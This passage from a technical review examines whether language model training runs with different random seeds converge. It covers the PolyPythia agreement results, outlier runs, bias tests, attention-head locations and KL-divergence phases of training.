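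That last variable creates a shortcut. If some tokens appear only as A and others only as B, a model can learn which token belongs where and ignore the pattern. When all tokens had fixed roles, accuracy on familiar prompts was still near its maximum. But with a vocabulary of 100 tokens and only two patterns, the models failed when the researchers reversed the roles. With a much larger vocabulary, they passed the reversed test at every level of bias.

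Li and Webb also tested whether a model represents the pattern itself. They changed its internal activity from the average for ABA to the average for ABB, or the reverse, and counted how often its answer changed to match. For a vocabulary of 100, the answer changed 5% of the time with two patterns and 95% of the time with ten. The shortcut worked less well with ten patterns.

The experiment used three to five seeds per condition, but only to compute averages and error bars, not to study disagreement between runs. The averages still show some convergence, because a mean flip rate of 100% is possible only if every run reached 100%. Intermediate averages are harder to interpret. On a related task about linking names to attributes, the flip rate fell to 44% when every token had a fixed role. The runs could all have had similar rates, or they could have split into a high group and a low group.

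Another recent experiment shows how the amount of conflicting evidence can decide between two rules. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-task Recurrence*, trained models on number sequences in which each term is the sum of the previous three:

qₜ = qₜ₋₁ + qₜ₋₂ + qₜ₋₃

Subtracting the same equation for the preceding term gives a two-term shortcut, qₜ = 2qₜ₋₁ − qₜ₋₄. It works for every prediction except the first, where qₜ₋₄ does not exist. Models readily learned shortcuts of this kind and got the first prediction wrong. When Chen and colleagues gave that prediction 40 times its normal weight in the loss, the models learned the original rule. Models also learned the original rule, without the extra weight, on sequences whose shortcut became available much later. These experiments compared sequences and training methods rather than seeds,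 but they support the view that runs follow a shortcut when the examples that contradict it contribute little to the loss.

### From small tasks to large models

The question experiments used a vocabulary of 72 words, and the researchers had removed every question that could distinguish the two rules. Ordinary English contains such questions, along with many kinds of center-embedded sentences. Qin and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which Transformers pretrained on Wikipedia or on transcripts of conversations with children used the main-clause rule after fine-tuning on the ambiguous questions. Separately pretrained large models would therefore probably agree on the question task. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* trained its models from scratch to rule out the influence of pretraining.

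Seeds also rarely disagree in a broader test of grammar. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) compared three seeds on 34 grammatical phenomena under 96 configurations, using sentence pairs like those in BLiMP. It converted accuracy to a scale from 0 to 1 and measured the gap between the best and worst seeds. The median gap was 0.02, or about one percentage point of accuracy for models well above chance. In a tenth of the conditions, the gap was at least 0.16, or about eight points. The scale understates some disagreements, because it puts a model that is always wrong only 0.07 away from one that guesses.

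Agreement seems to depend on how many varied examples separate the possible rules, and that number can be small even in a very large dataset. A model trained on trillions of tokens has seen countless relative clauses, but perhaps only a few texts that show how to act in some unusual situation. For such behavior, it could be in the same position as a small model with a mixed training set. This is an inference from small experiments, and it is hard to check because few seeds are available for larger models. If one run in ten follows a different rule, a sample of three runs will miss it 73% of the time, and a sample of ten will miss it 35% of the time.

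## March 2025: Fifty Pythia runs and the answers they give

Madaan and colleagues had shown that separately pretrained models can reach nearly the same total benchmark scores, which leaves open whether they give the same answers. In March 2025, van der Wal and colleagues released the PolyPythias, a set of fifty pretraining runs, and compared the models' answers.

The original Pythia family has ten models, from 14 million to 12 billion weights, each pretrained once. The group took five of the smaller sizes (14M, 31M, 70M, 160M and 410M) and trained each one nine more times. Counting the original, called seed 0, each size has ten runs. Each run lasts 143,000 steps and covers about 300 billion tokens of the Pile, a large collection of English documents. Each new seed changes the starting weights and how the text is packed into sequences. The release has 154 checkpoints per run: one from before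 training, ten from the first 512 steps and one from every thousandth step.

These models are far smaller than the 7B runs, but they trained on many more tokens per weight, roughly 730 in a 410M run compared with 30 in the 7B runs. The group did not train models larger than 410M because of the cost of computing.

### Similar scores, different answers

The group tested the models on eight sets of questions. On four of them, including the harder of the two ARC sets of school science questions, even the 410M models did no better than guessing. On the other four (ARC-Easy, SciQ, PIQA and LAMBADA), larger models scored higher, and the ten runs of each size generally had similar accuracy, except for two at 410M. Most of the improvement came after step 1,000. At the four smaller sizes, accuracy then fell between steps 10,000 and 100,000, a known weakness of small models that train for a long time.

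The remaining differences in accuracy are not all test noise. For each size, the group rescaled the ten final scores on each of the four informative tests to a standard deviation of 1, then averaged each run's four results. The variance of these averages is (1 + 3r)/4, where r is the mean correlation between tests, so it would be about 0.25 if scores on different tests were uncorrelated. It was between 0.58 and 0.84 at the four smaller sizes, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.4 to 0.8. Some runs therefore ended up slightly better than others across the four tests, although ten runs per size leave the exact correlations uncertain.

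The runs agreed on individual answers much less than one might expect from their similar totals. Van der Wal and colleagues measured this agreement with the answer-based form of Cohen's kappa, comparing each run with the seed 0 run of the same model size. They also compared each checkpoint with the final model of its own run.

| Training step | Agreement with seed 0 | Agreement with the run's own final answers |
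|---|---|---|
| About 1,000 | 0.7 (the peak) | 0.5 |
| About 10,000 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 143,000 | 0.5 | 1 (by definition) |

If the models choose four options equally often, a kappa of 0.5 means that two finished runs give different answers to three out of eight questions. Two finished runs agree about as much as a single run's final answers agree with its own answers at step 1,000, when it had processed less than 1% of its training text. The MultiBERTs agreed far more, matching on 90% of MNLI answers, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.85. But unlike the Pythia models, they had been fine-tuned on labeled examples of the task, which makes their answers more alike.

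#### Why agreement peaks early

It seems odd that the runs agree most when they know least. Van der Wal and colleagues suggest that all the models start out choosing the same wrong answers. They cite earlier findings that language models first learn how common each token is and only later make much use of context. At that stage, a model scores an answer mainly by its wording. Suppose that one option is "water", another is "chlorophyll", and "water" is a thousand times more common in the training text. The model will prefer "water" whatever the question is, and so will every other run, because they all learned the same frequencies. Once the models begin to use the question, their answers can change in different ways. (A completely untrained model is another matter, since its preferences come from its random weights and other runs have no reason to share them.)

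The kappas fit this explanation, since at step 1,000 the runs agree more with one another than with their own final answers. It is still a hypothesis, which researchers could test by comparing the early answers with those of a simple word-frequency model.

*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) provides separate evidence that runs can share a temporary mistake, though to different degrees. It examined nine 160M Pythia runs on a task with a repeated name, and all nine scored below chance for part of training. Accuracy at the lowest point averaged 27.7% across the runs and ranged from 14.7% to 36.3%. Replacing the second occurrence of the name with a different name weakened the preference for the wrong answer in every run.

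#### How much of the disagreement is guessing

A final kappa of 0.5 could mean that the runs learned different things, or only that weak models are guessing. If two runs learned the same half of the answers and chose at random on the rest, kappa would be 0.5 and guessing would cause all of the disagreement. Guessing can also raise kappa, because these models do not choose at random. The test software takes the option with the highest probability, so a model that has not learned the answer may still favor short options or familiar words. Two runs with the same tendencies would agree on questions that neither can answer.

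The interpretation of 0.5 therefore depends on how accurate the models are. The table shows the expected kappa for two equally accurate models on four-option questions, assuming their errors are independent and spread evenly across the three wrong options.

| Accuracy of each model | Expected kappa |
|---|---|
| 25% | 0.00 |
| 40% | 0.04 |
| 60% | 0.22 |
| 80% | 0.54 |

A kappa of 0.5 is no more agreement than accuracy alone would produce between two models that are right 80% of the time, but it is far more than accuracy alone would produce between two that are right 40% of the time. The less accurate pair would agree on 62.5% of the questions but could both be right on at most 40%, so they would have to give the same wrong answer on at least 22.5%. If they chose randomly among the wrong options, they would give the same wrong answer on at most 20%, even if they missed exactly the same questions.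 Shared preferences for particular wrong answers would have to explain the rest.

Because accuracy rises with model size, a kappa near 0.5 can mean something different at 14M than at 410M. Counting agreements on right and wrong answers separately would show the difference. This would require no new training, since the checkpoints are public.

By the second measure of agreement, each run moves steadily toward its own final answers after step 10,000, but the runs do not move toward one another. So the disagreement is a lasting difference between runs, not just answers that keep changing within each run. Some of the movement toward final answers is expected, because each checkpoint is compared with the run's final checkpoint and the learning rate, which controls the size of each weight change, shrinks late in training. A lasting difference can also be trivial, because when two options are almost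 tied, the seed may decide which one comes out ahead, and the choice can then stay fixed.

#### Only one reference run

Every comparison between runs involves seed 0, so only 9 of the 45 possible pairs at each size were compared. If seed 0 were unusual, all nine kappas would be low even if the other runs agreed well with one another. The design can also hide groups like the ones Zhao and colleagues found in small models. If seed 0 belonged to a group of three similar runs, it would agree well with two runs and poorly with seven, and the plotted median would reflect only the seven. Comparing the other 36 pairs would show whether either of these happened.

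### Two runs that went wrong

Runs of the same size reached similar accuracies, except for seeds 3 and 4 at 410M. Van der Wal and colleagues classed a run as an outlier if its final accuracy on the informative tests was more than two standard deviations from the mean for its size. Only these two runs were outliers, and they were also the only ones with loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the training loss.

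To find out when the outliers left the usual course, the group fitted a hidden Markov model. Such a model treats a series of measurements as the output of a system that moves between a few hidden states, each with its own typical measurements. The procedure has four steps:

1. For every checkpoint, compute 14 statistics of the weights, such as their average size, their variance and the spread of the singular values, which describe how strongly a weight matrix stretches its input in different directions.
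2. Rescale each statistic across the runs of one size.
3. Fit a model with five states, numbered 0 to 4, and assign each checkpoint to one of them.
4. List the states in the order in which a run passes through them. The group calls the result a training map.

Stable runs moved through the states in order. The two outliers entered state 2 early, jumped to state 4 instead of making the normal move to state 3, and later fell back to an earlier state. The variance of the singular values rose at the jump, then dropped sharply as the runs fell back. Accuracy dropped with it.

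#### Why the warning came so late

In hindsight, the weights of the outliers looked abnormal long before accuracy suffered. The group predicted each run's final accuracy from the number of checkpoints it spent in each state. At 410M, the predictions had an R² of 0.99, where 1 means that they explain all the variation. States learned from the 31M, 70M or 160M runs worked nearly as well, with an R² of at least 0.96. But predictions from an incomplete run were unreliable until at least step 120,000, 84% of the way through training, which limits their use for stopping bad runs early.

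The method may explain this, because an outlier's counts become clearly abnormal only after it has spent many checkpoints in the wrong states. Entering state 2 early is also a weak warning sign at this size, because the timing varied widely even among the eight stable runs. They entered state 2 at about step 35,000 on average, with a spread of 24,000 steps. (These figures come from the paper's table, but its text places most of the moves earlier.) At 160M, where all ten runs were stable, the spread was only 800 steps.

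The near-perfect fit at 410M is also less impressive than it looks. With ten runs and four free counts (the fifth follows from the others), even unrelated counts would give an R² of about 0.44 on average. At the four smaller sizes, R² ranged from 0.03 to 0.75. The high value at 410M seems to depend mostly on one run. The paper lists what appears to be a predicted score for each seed, with seed 4 about 2.8 standard deviations below the mean and seed 3 only about 0.6 below. The training maps can reveal a badly failed run, but there is little sign that they can separate slightly better runs from slightly worse ones.

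Two failures are too few to show that larger models fail more often. If two of the fifty runs had failed at random, there would be an 18% chance that both were the same size. A developer would probably notice the loss spikes and restart the run, so such failures matter most for research on released checkpoints. In *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, the kinds of text that contribute most and least to training changed in much the same way across runs, except in the 410M run with seed 3. A study that includes this run could find less agreement between runs than the recipe typically produces.

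### Starting weights and data order at 160M

In the fifty main runs, the starting weights and the data order change together. The release also includes six 160M runs that were meant to vary them separately. Three combine the original starting weights with new data orders, and the other three were supposed to combine new starting weights with the original data order. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) checked the released files and found that those last three runs do not have new starting weights.

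The step 0 checkpoints contain new random weights, but by step 1 exact copies of the original Pythia-160M weights have replaced them. A trace of the discarded weights seems to have survived in the optimizer, which keeps running averages of past gradients (how the loss changes with each weight). Tang and colleagues calculated the update that such a leftover gradient would cause, and it matched the actual update almost exactly in all three runs. These runs are therefore slightly disturbed repeats of Pythia-160M. The same check confirmed that the main 160M runs with seeds 1 to 3 have their own starting weights.

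The error affects later work that used these runs to study starting weights, including the comparison in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* and three of the nine runs in *Copying Before Suppression*. Agreement among runs with the same starting weights can't show that starting weights make little difference.

By the end of training, the accidentally disturbed repeats were about as far from Pythia-160M in their weights as the runs with new data orders. Tang and colleagues also retrained Pythia-160M with the same starting weights, data order and software version, but on 8 graphics processors instead of 32. They were studying how a preference, such as one for a particular animal, can pass from one model to another through training on apparently unrelated numbers. The preference passed between the original and its repeat only about as strongly as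 between models with the same starting weights but different data orders.

Both results support the idea that training amplifies very small early differences. But neither involved comparing answers to test questions, so it is unclear whether such repeats disagree as often as runs with new seeds.

### Are the differences in gender bias real?

Van der Wal and colleagues used three tests to track how the models handle gender. One part of BLiMP checks whether a model assigns a higher probability to sentences in which gendered words agree. CrowS-Pairs contains pairs of sentences in which one is more stereotypical than the other. Simple Co-occurrence Bias compares the probabilities of words such as "man" and "woman" in simple templates.

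Between steps 100 and 1,000, the models started to learn gender agreement and shifted suddenly toward male words. Stereotypical choices on CrowS-Pairs also increased around this time, but less sharply. Bias scores varied a good deal across seeds. The authors suspect this reflects unreliable tests, with too few or badly written items, rather than real differences in bias.

Small tests can make runs look more different than they are. On a test with 300 sentence pairs, runs that are equally biased in general could still have a seed spread of up to 2.9 points if their answers flip independently from pair to pair.

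The MultiBERTs results are harder to explain in this way. Winogender is also a small test, but Sellam and colleagues trained several classifiers on each pretrained model, which let them show that the pretraining seed contributed to the spread. The Pythia study did not include such repeated measurements, so it is hard to tell stable differences between runs from noise.

The two findings may still be compatible. All the MultiBERTs were tested on the same 60 occupations, so the differences between them could be stable but specific to those occupations. Another bias test might rank the models differently. Sellam and colleagues have good evidence that the pretraining seed changes the score on their test, but less evidence that it changes gender bias in general.

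Comparing scores on two bias tests could help show whether the Pythia runs really differ in bias. If they do, the more biased runs should tend to score higher on both CrowS-Pairs and Simple Co-occurrence Bias. With ten runs at one size, the correlation between the tests would have to exceed about 0.63 to be significant at the 5% level, but combining the five sizes would make a weaker correlation detectable. Until someone does this, poor tests are a plausible but unproven explanation for the spread in the Pythia scores.

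### Similarity inside the models

Runs that give different answers may still process language in similar ways. Van der Wal and colleagues looked for such similarities using probes, simple classifiers that predict a property of a word or text from the model's internal activity. They probed for seven properties, including parts of speech, names and sentiment. At each model size, the probes' scores rose similarly across seeds, starting at about step 1,000 and mostly leveling off by step 10,000.

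The paper concludes that representations remain similar across seeds, but its measurements support only the narrower claim that the runs contain similar amounts of linguistic information at similar times. Because each run has its own probes, two runs could store this information quite differently and still get the same scores. The paper also compares representations more directly by measuring the angle between probes, but only for successive checkpoints of the same run. That angle was largest between steps 1,000 and 10,000, then shrank to about 20 degrees by the end of training.

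#### The same kind of head in different places

Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, studied how nine seeds of Pythia-14M distinguish the meanings of an ambiguous word, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". For each seed, they measured how well the model's representations of such words predicted people's judgments of how closely two uses are related. They also looked for the attention head that most strongly linked the noun to the word before it.

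In all nine runs, performance on this task changed sharply at similar checkpoints, and attention to the earlier word grew most between steps 1,000 and 2,000. The strongest head was in layer 3 in about half of the runs and in layer 4 in the others. Rivière and Trott describe the runs as trained on the same sequence of tokens, but each PolyPythia seed has newly packed data. The strongest head's layer could therefore depend on the starting weights, the data or both.

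Disabling two such heads in the original 14M model clearly lowered its performance. The paper does not report this experiment for the nine other runs, so it is unclear whether heads in layers 3 and 4 contribute equally.

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, found a similar pattern for heads that attend to the previous token. He examined nine seeds at each of four sizes, from 14M to 410M parameters. The heads appeared at around step 1,000, but their positions varied considerably. The curves showing how this attention developed had an average correlation of 0.99 between runs of the same size. Any two curves that start flat, rise once and level off will correlate strongly, and even runs of different sizes averaged 0.95. The correlation is good evidence of similar timing but little evidence of what the heads contribute to the models'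 predictions.

#### Four seeds of a very small model

Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, studied a model with only three million weights, two layers and 16 attention heads. They trained it from four seeds, each with different starting weights and a different batch order. For each head, they estimated whether it helps or hinders the prediction of a given token in its context. They checked, across many small changes to the weights, whether changes to the head that hurt overall performance also made the token less probable. If so, the head supports that token. This gives each token 16 numbers, one per head, and software places tokens with similar numbers close together on a map.

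The four maps had much the same overall shape, with the same kinds of tokens, such as word endings and spaces, in similar regions. But the heads that performed particular jobs differed. In the table, 0:1 means head 1 in layer 0.

| Seed | Attend to the previous token | Attend to the current token | Induction heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0:1, 0:4 | 0:5 | 1:6, 1:7 |
| 2 | 0:1 | 0:6 | 1:0 |
| 3 | 0:4 | 0:2 | 1:6 |
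| 4 | 0:0, 0:3 | 0:6 | 1:1, 1:3 |

An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. The heads' index numbers make the runs look more different than they are. Heads in the same layer work in parallel, so swapping two of them, together with their connections, leaves the model's output unchanged. The number of induction heads is a more meaningful difference, with one in seeds 2 and 3 and two in seeds 1 and 4. The difference between layers 3 and 4 in Pythia-14M is also more meaningful, because each layer works on the output of the layer before it.

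The similarity between the maps also calls for some caution. In seed 1, a single direction, running from tokens that nearly all heads support to tokens that nearly all heads oppose, accounts for 95% of the variation in the 16 numbers. If the other seeds have an equally dominant direction, their maps could look alike even if many smaller details differed. Wang and colleagues compared the maps mainly by eye, but noticed one difference: a cluster of space tokens broke away from the rest during training in seeds 1 and 2, but not in seeds 3 and 4.

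#### What internal similarity implies for behavior

Runs with similar internals can still have a kappa near 0.5. Two runs can both have a head that links nouns to adjectives and still choose different answers to a science question, because a small difference in probability can decide between two options. Runs with different internals can also behave the same way, as the example of swapped heads shows. A component helps predict behavior when researchers know how it affects the answer. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues came close to this in their bracket experiment, where a certain kind of head usually indicated which rule a model followed.

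For Pythia-14M, researchers could check whether runs with the key head in layer 3 agree more with one another than with runs that have it in layer 4. The head's location also matters for safety tools that monitor a model's internal activity. Another run of the same recipe will probably develop a similar head at about the same stage of training, but a monitor built to read layer 3 could miss the head if it forms in layer 4. Developers would have to locate it again in each new run.

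## September 2025: Where next-word predictions agree and where they differ

Van der Wal and colleagues compared only the answers that the Pythia runs chose, not how much probability each run gave to the other options. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) compared the runs' complete next-token predictions on ordinary text, from before the first training step to near the end of training.

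### A distance between two predictions

If two runs read the same preceding text and give the distributions p and q for the next token, the KL divergence between them is

KL(p ‖ q) = Σₛ p(s) · log [p(s) / q(s)]

where the sum covers every token s in the vocabulary. Suppose the vocabulary had only three words:

| Next word | Run A | Run B | A · log(A/B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| rain | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2355 |
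| snow | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.0811 |
| hail | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.0693 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 0.0851 |

Using natural logarithms, the difference between the runs is about 0.085 nats. Swapping the runs changes it to 0.092, because the formula weights each ratio by the first run's probability. Both runs give "rain" the highest probability, so comparing only their top choices would show full agreement.

Fehlauer and colleagues define convergence in a given context as the negative of the expected KL divergence between two runs of one recipe:

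conv(context) = −E[KL(p_θ ‖ p_θ′)]

Here θ and θ′ are the weights of two runs drawn at random. The value is zero when all runs make identical predictions and becomes more negative as their predictions differ more. Averaging over many contexts gives one figure for a whole text.

### What correlation misses

Other researchers had compared runs by correlating their surprisals (their losses on single tokens). Fehlauer and colleagues give two examples of how this correlation can mislead.

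Two untrained models make almost identical predictions because each gives nearly the same probability to every token, with small random deviations. If the deviations are around 1%, the KL divergence between the models is only about 0.0001 nats. The correlation between their predictions is still close to zero, because one model's deviations are unrelated to the other's.

The other is a pair of models that predict from word frequencies alone. They differ only in temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens a distribution. A temperature of 0.5 squares every probability and rescales the results to add up to 1, which turns (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) into roughly (0.91, 0.07, 0.02). The two models' surprisals then correlate perfectly, but the KL divergence is 0.19 nats, more than twice that in the weather example.

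Separately trained models make highly correlated next-word predictions. Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, trained five GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters from different seeds and compared their surprisals on a million tokens of unseen text. After step 1,000, the correlation between runs stayed above 0.95. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, trained six seeds of each of three architectures, a Transformer and two that process text quite differently. From step 80 onward, the correlations were at least 0.93, both between seeds and between architectures. These runs lasted only 4,000 steps, or about 2.1 billion tokens, so the figure describes early training.

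Much of this similarity comes from simple statistics that any competent model learns. Michaelov and colleagues explained up to 98% of the variation in the models' log-probabilities using a word's frequency, its probability given the few words before it, and its similarity in meaning to the context. The predictions of two models that have learned these statistics will correlate highly, whatever else the models have learned.

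A correlation of 0.95 also allows sizeable differences between runs. If surprisals have a standard deviation of 3 nats across tokens, the typical gap between two runs on the same token is 3 × √(2 × 0.05), or about 0.95 nats. One run then assigns the token about 2.6 times the probability the other does.

### Four phases of training

Fehlauer and colleagues used five of the ten runs at each PolyPythia size (seeds 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9). They compared the runs in pairs, without the single reference run that complicates the kappa results. The text was 4,662 tokens sampled from a part of the Pile that the models had not trained on. The checkpoints range from step 0 to step 128,000, about 90% of the way through training, and the step number roughly doubles from one checkpoint to the next.

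The distance between runs did not simply shrink with training. It went through four phases:

| Phase | Steps | Tokens seen by the end | Predictions | Distance between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0–16 | 34 million | Nearly equal for all tokens | Hardly changes |
| Sharp convergence | 16–256 | 540 million | Approach word frequencies | Falls quickly |
| Sharp divergence | 256–2,000 | 4.2 billion | Begin to depend on context | Rises quickly |
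| Slow reconvergence | From 2,000 | 268 billion at the last checkpoint | Depend on context | Falls slowly in larger models |

In the uniform phase, the runs make similar predictions because none of them has learned anything yet. The learning rate is also still very low, so the weights barely move.

The runs then learn the same word frequencies. Van der Wal and colleagues had proposed that this stage explains the early peak in kappa. Behavior is very uniform at this point. When the models that Chang and colleagues trained generated text at step 100, 99.8% of the tokens were "the", a comma or a period.

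After step 256, the runs begin to use context, and at first each uses it differently. The first three phases together take up less than 1.5% of training, and the fourth takes up the rest.

The correlation studies found a similar sequence. In the GPT-2 runs, predictions were most similar when they matched word frequencies, became less similar as the models learned to use the preceding four words, and then grew steadily more similar until the end of training. Michaelov and colleagues found that models with 14 million to 12 billion weights learn these statistics in the same order, starting with single words and moving on to longer and longer sequences. Runs can therefore learn the same statistics in the same order and still differ in their predictions of particular words.

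The timing depends on the training setup. The GPT-2 runs came closest to word frequencies around step 1,000, which was only 33 million tokens into training because their batches were 64 times smaller than Pythia's. Even among the Pythia runs, the two measures show the closest agreement at different steps. Kappa was highest around step 1,000, when the KL divergence had already been rising for hundreds of steps. A model's top prediction can stay the same for a while as its probabilities change.

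### How runs improve and still grow apart

The loss of the Pythia models fell throughout training, even while the runs diverged. To see how both can happen, suppose the text so far is "She poured a glass of", and in English as a whole the next word is "water" 40% of the time and "milk" 40% of the time.

| Next word | Actual share | Both runs, early | Run A, later | Run B, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
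| water | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| milk | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| the | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| anything else | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Average loss | 1.19 (the minimum) | 2.59 | 1.31 | 1.31 |

Early in training, both runs predict from word frequencies and give "the" a probability of 70%. Their predictions are poor but identical, so the KL divergence between them is zero. Later, both predict that a drink comes next, and their loss has fallen by half. But one run favors water and the other milk, so the KL divergence has risen to 0.44 nats.

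The runs can diverge only so far if their predictions are approaching the actual next-word frequencies, since two runs that both matched those frequencies would also match each other. The slow reconvergence is consistent with the runs approaching these frequencies from different sides. How close they get depends on model size.

### Larger models reconverge faster

After step 2,000, the distance between runs shrank faster in larger models. In the smallest ones it mostly stayed where it was, and these runs ended training about as far apart as they began. (The conference version of the paper says that the smallest models end with a "higher" value, where the other version says "similar". Fehlauer and colleagues conclude in both that these runs do not converge on a shared solution.)

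One bad run probably doesn't explain the result. The five 410M runs include seed 3, one of the two with loss spikes, which is in four of the ten possible pairs. If it affected the final average at all, it most likely made the largest models look less alike than they usually are.

The smallest models end training as far apart as they began, but untrained models are close together only in the sense that none of them favors any token much. A uniform prediction over 50,000 tokens has an entropy of 10.8 nats, so a trained model whose predictions have an average entropy of 3 nats has moved 7.8 nats away from uniform. Two trained runs that are half a nat apart have therefore learned a great deal in common. However, the smallest models show no clear gain in agreement from the last 98% of their training.

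Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that a model may need to be a certain size to learn stable predictions. But every model trained on the same 300 billion tokens, so the 14M models saw about 29 times as much text per parameter as the 410M models. The experiment therefore does not separate the effect of size from the effect of text per parameter.

The drop in accuracy at the four smaller sizes may be related. Van der Wal and colleagues link it to earlier findings that the internal representations of small models have too few dimensions for the large vocabulary they must predict. If the same limit makes small runs differ in their predictions, the difference between 14 million and 410 million weights is weak evidence about what happens between 7 billion and 70 billion, where representations are much larger. The largest model in this experiment is far smaller than the models people use as assistants.

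### Which words the runs agree on

In the first two phases, the distance between runs was about the same everywhere in the text, since the models were not yet using context. Later it varied widely from one position to the next, which the averages do not show.

Fehlauer and colleagues grouped the positions by how frequent the actual next token was. The distance between runs settled at a low level during the third phase for frequent tokens. For rare tokens, the runs diverged sharply and ended further apart than they were before training.

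The runs also made similar predictions when the next word was a function word, such as "the", "she", "of" or "might", and differed more when it was a content word, meaning a noun, verb or adjective. Among verbs, the runs agreed more on simple forms such as the past tense than on participles.

Even at 410M, where the next word was a singular noun, plural noun or name, the runs' predictions ended at least as far apart as they started. The reconvergence of the largest models must therefore come mainly from other kinds of words.

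#### Frequency, word class and predictability

Token frequency is not the only influence on KL divergence. The paper lists tokens with small, medium and large divergences, but doesn't give the model size. The smallest values, from 0.01 to 0.07, include "ptions", "ied" and the "'t" of words like "don't". "Ptions" is not a common token, but the letters before it leave few alternatives. Values in the middle of the list are around 0.41. The largest include fragments such as "äll" (2.29) and "LEY" (2.87).

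Fehlauer and colleagues sorted tokens by how well the finished model predicted them. The runs agreed strongly on tokens that were almost certain. Among less predictable tokens, the degree of predictability hardly mattered, and the runs differed about as much where a model gave the correct token a 1 in 2 chance as where it gave it a 1 in 256 chance.

Because function words are also frequent, the group fitted a regression to estimate the two effects together. It predicted convergence from the logarithm of the token's frequency, the classes of the next and previous tokens, and the model size. Around step 256, the coefficient for frequency reached about 0.05. If the logarithm is natural, this means that runs were about 0.23 nats closer together for a token a hundred times as common. The regression did not include predictability, so it cannot show how much of the frequency effect is due to common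 words often being easier to predict.

Chang and colleagues had done a similar analysis of their five GPT-2 runs, measuring how much each token's learning curve differed between runs. Frequency alone explained 19.5% of the variation in this measure. Word class explained only another 2.6 percentage points when added after all the other features. With frequency and the other features accounted for, function words tended to vary a good deal between runs, so their apparent stability probably comes mostly from how common they are. Nouns still varied more than verbs, as in the Pythia runs.

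The six features in that analysis together explained 28% of the variation, so most of what makes a particular prediction differ between runs is still unexplained. The two studies also measure slightly different things, because a learning curve covers all of training and a KL divergence covers one checkpoint.

If the pattern holds in larger models, a second run would be most informative about names and other rare nouns, which often carry the factual content of a sentence. An average over all the words in a text would understate the differences between runs on these nouns, because common words make up so much of any text. But even when two runs assign different probabilities, both may predict the wrong name.

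#### A small sample of English

The sample of 4,662 tokens is about as long as a magazine article, and part of it is computer code. It is large enough to show the four phases, which appear at every model size. The findings for rare words are less certain, because a sample this small contains few examples of any one kind, and many of them can come from a single document. For example, "ley" and "LEY" are both among the tokens with the largest distances, and they could be pieces of the same name.

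The text is also almost entirely English. In a language with many more word forms, more tokens would be rare, and runs might agree less. Fehlauer and colleagues leave this question open.

### Grammar pairs and the MultiBERTs

The group repeated the comparison on the sentence pairs of the grammar test BLiMP. They kept only the probabilities of the two sentences in a pair and rescaled them to add up to 1:

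p̂(correct) = p(correct) / [p(correct) + p(incorrect)]

The KL divergence between runs, computed over these two options, broadly followed the same four phases, so the pattern is not limited to predicting the next token in running text.

Two runs can be close on this measure and still choose different sentences. If one gives the correct sentence a probability of 60% and the other 40%, they are only 0.08 nats apart. This is one reason the distance between larger models can shrink while kappa on multiple-choice questions stays near 0.5. Another is that the questions differ from running text, where many tokens are easy to predict.

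The MultiBERTs, a different kind of model that fills in hidden words, also moved apart at first and then slowly came closer. Their release has no checkpoints between step 0 and step 20,000, so the first two phases can't be observed. By step 20,000, a MultiBERT had processed about 2.6 billion tokens. A Pythia model reaches that number around step 1,250, in the middle of its divergence phase, so the MultiBERT timing is at least compatible with Pythia's.

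### Why the runs begin to reconverge

Fehlauer and colleagues found that reconvergence starts at about the same time as the models get better at using long contexts. They measured long-context use by how much easier the 500th token of a text became to predict when the model could read the previous 400 tokens instead of 50. Researchers often attribute such gains to induction heads, which copy from earlier in the text. The group suggests that induction heads may also stabilize training. This is plausible because copying from the context can give the same result on the same text in every run.

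The evidence for this explanation is a coincidence in time, and the timing is loose. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) cites earlier work that places the emergence of induction heads at roughly 2 to 5 billion tokens, which is between steps 950 and 2,400 for Pythia. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, derived a formula for the training step at which the heads start to form:

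U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 · C^0.62)

Pythia trains on batches of B = 1,024 sequences, each C = 2,048 tokens long, so the formula gives about step 390. This is the start of a gradual rise, so it does not necessarily conflict with the later dates. But if the formula is right, induction heads start forming near the beginning of the divergence phase, and the runs continue to move apart for well over a thousand steps after that.

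Induction heads also don't explain the effect of size. Aoyama and colleagues found that model size did not help predict when the heads appear. If small models develop them on the same schedule as large ones, something else must account for the difference in reconvergence. Better use of context doesn't prove that induction heads are responsible, either. Aoyama and colleagues mention a competing finding that another type of attention head is mainly responsible for a model's ability to learn a task from examples in its prompt.

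The learning rate is another possible cause. In the Pythia recipe, it rises until about step 2,000, then declines until the end of training. The three early phases coincide with the rise, and the reconvergence coincides with the decline. A high learning rate makes each run fluctuate more between steps, so lowering it could bring the runs closer just by reducing this noise. Fehlauer and colleagues acknowledge that the rising learning rate may have affected their results, but point out that the three smallest sizes share one schedule and still differ in convergence, so the learning rate cannot be the only influence. It could still determine when the reconvergence begins.

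An experiment could separate the two explanations. Aoyama and colleagues found that induction heads did not form when only 30% of the training passages contained a repeated pair of tokens. Researchers could train several seeds on such text and several on ordinary text, using both a declining and a constant learning rate for each. If the runs without induction heads still reconverged when the learning rate declined, reconvergence would not require the heads. If runs with a constant learning rate also reconverged, the decline could not be the whole cause.

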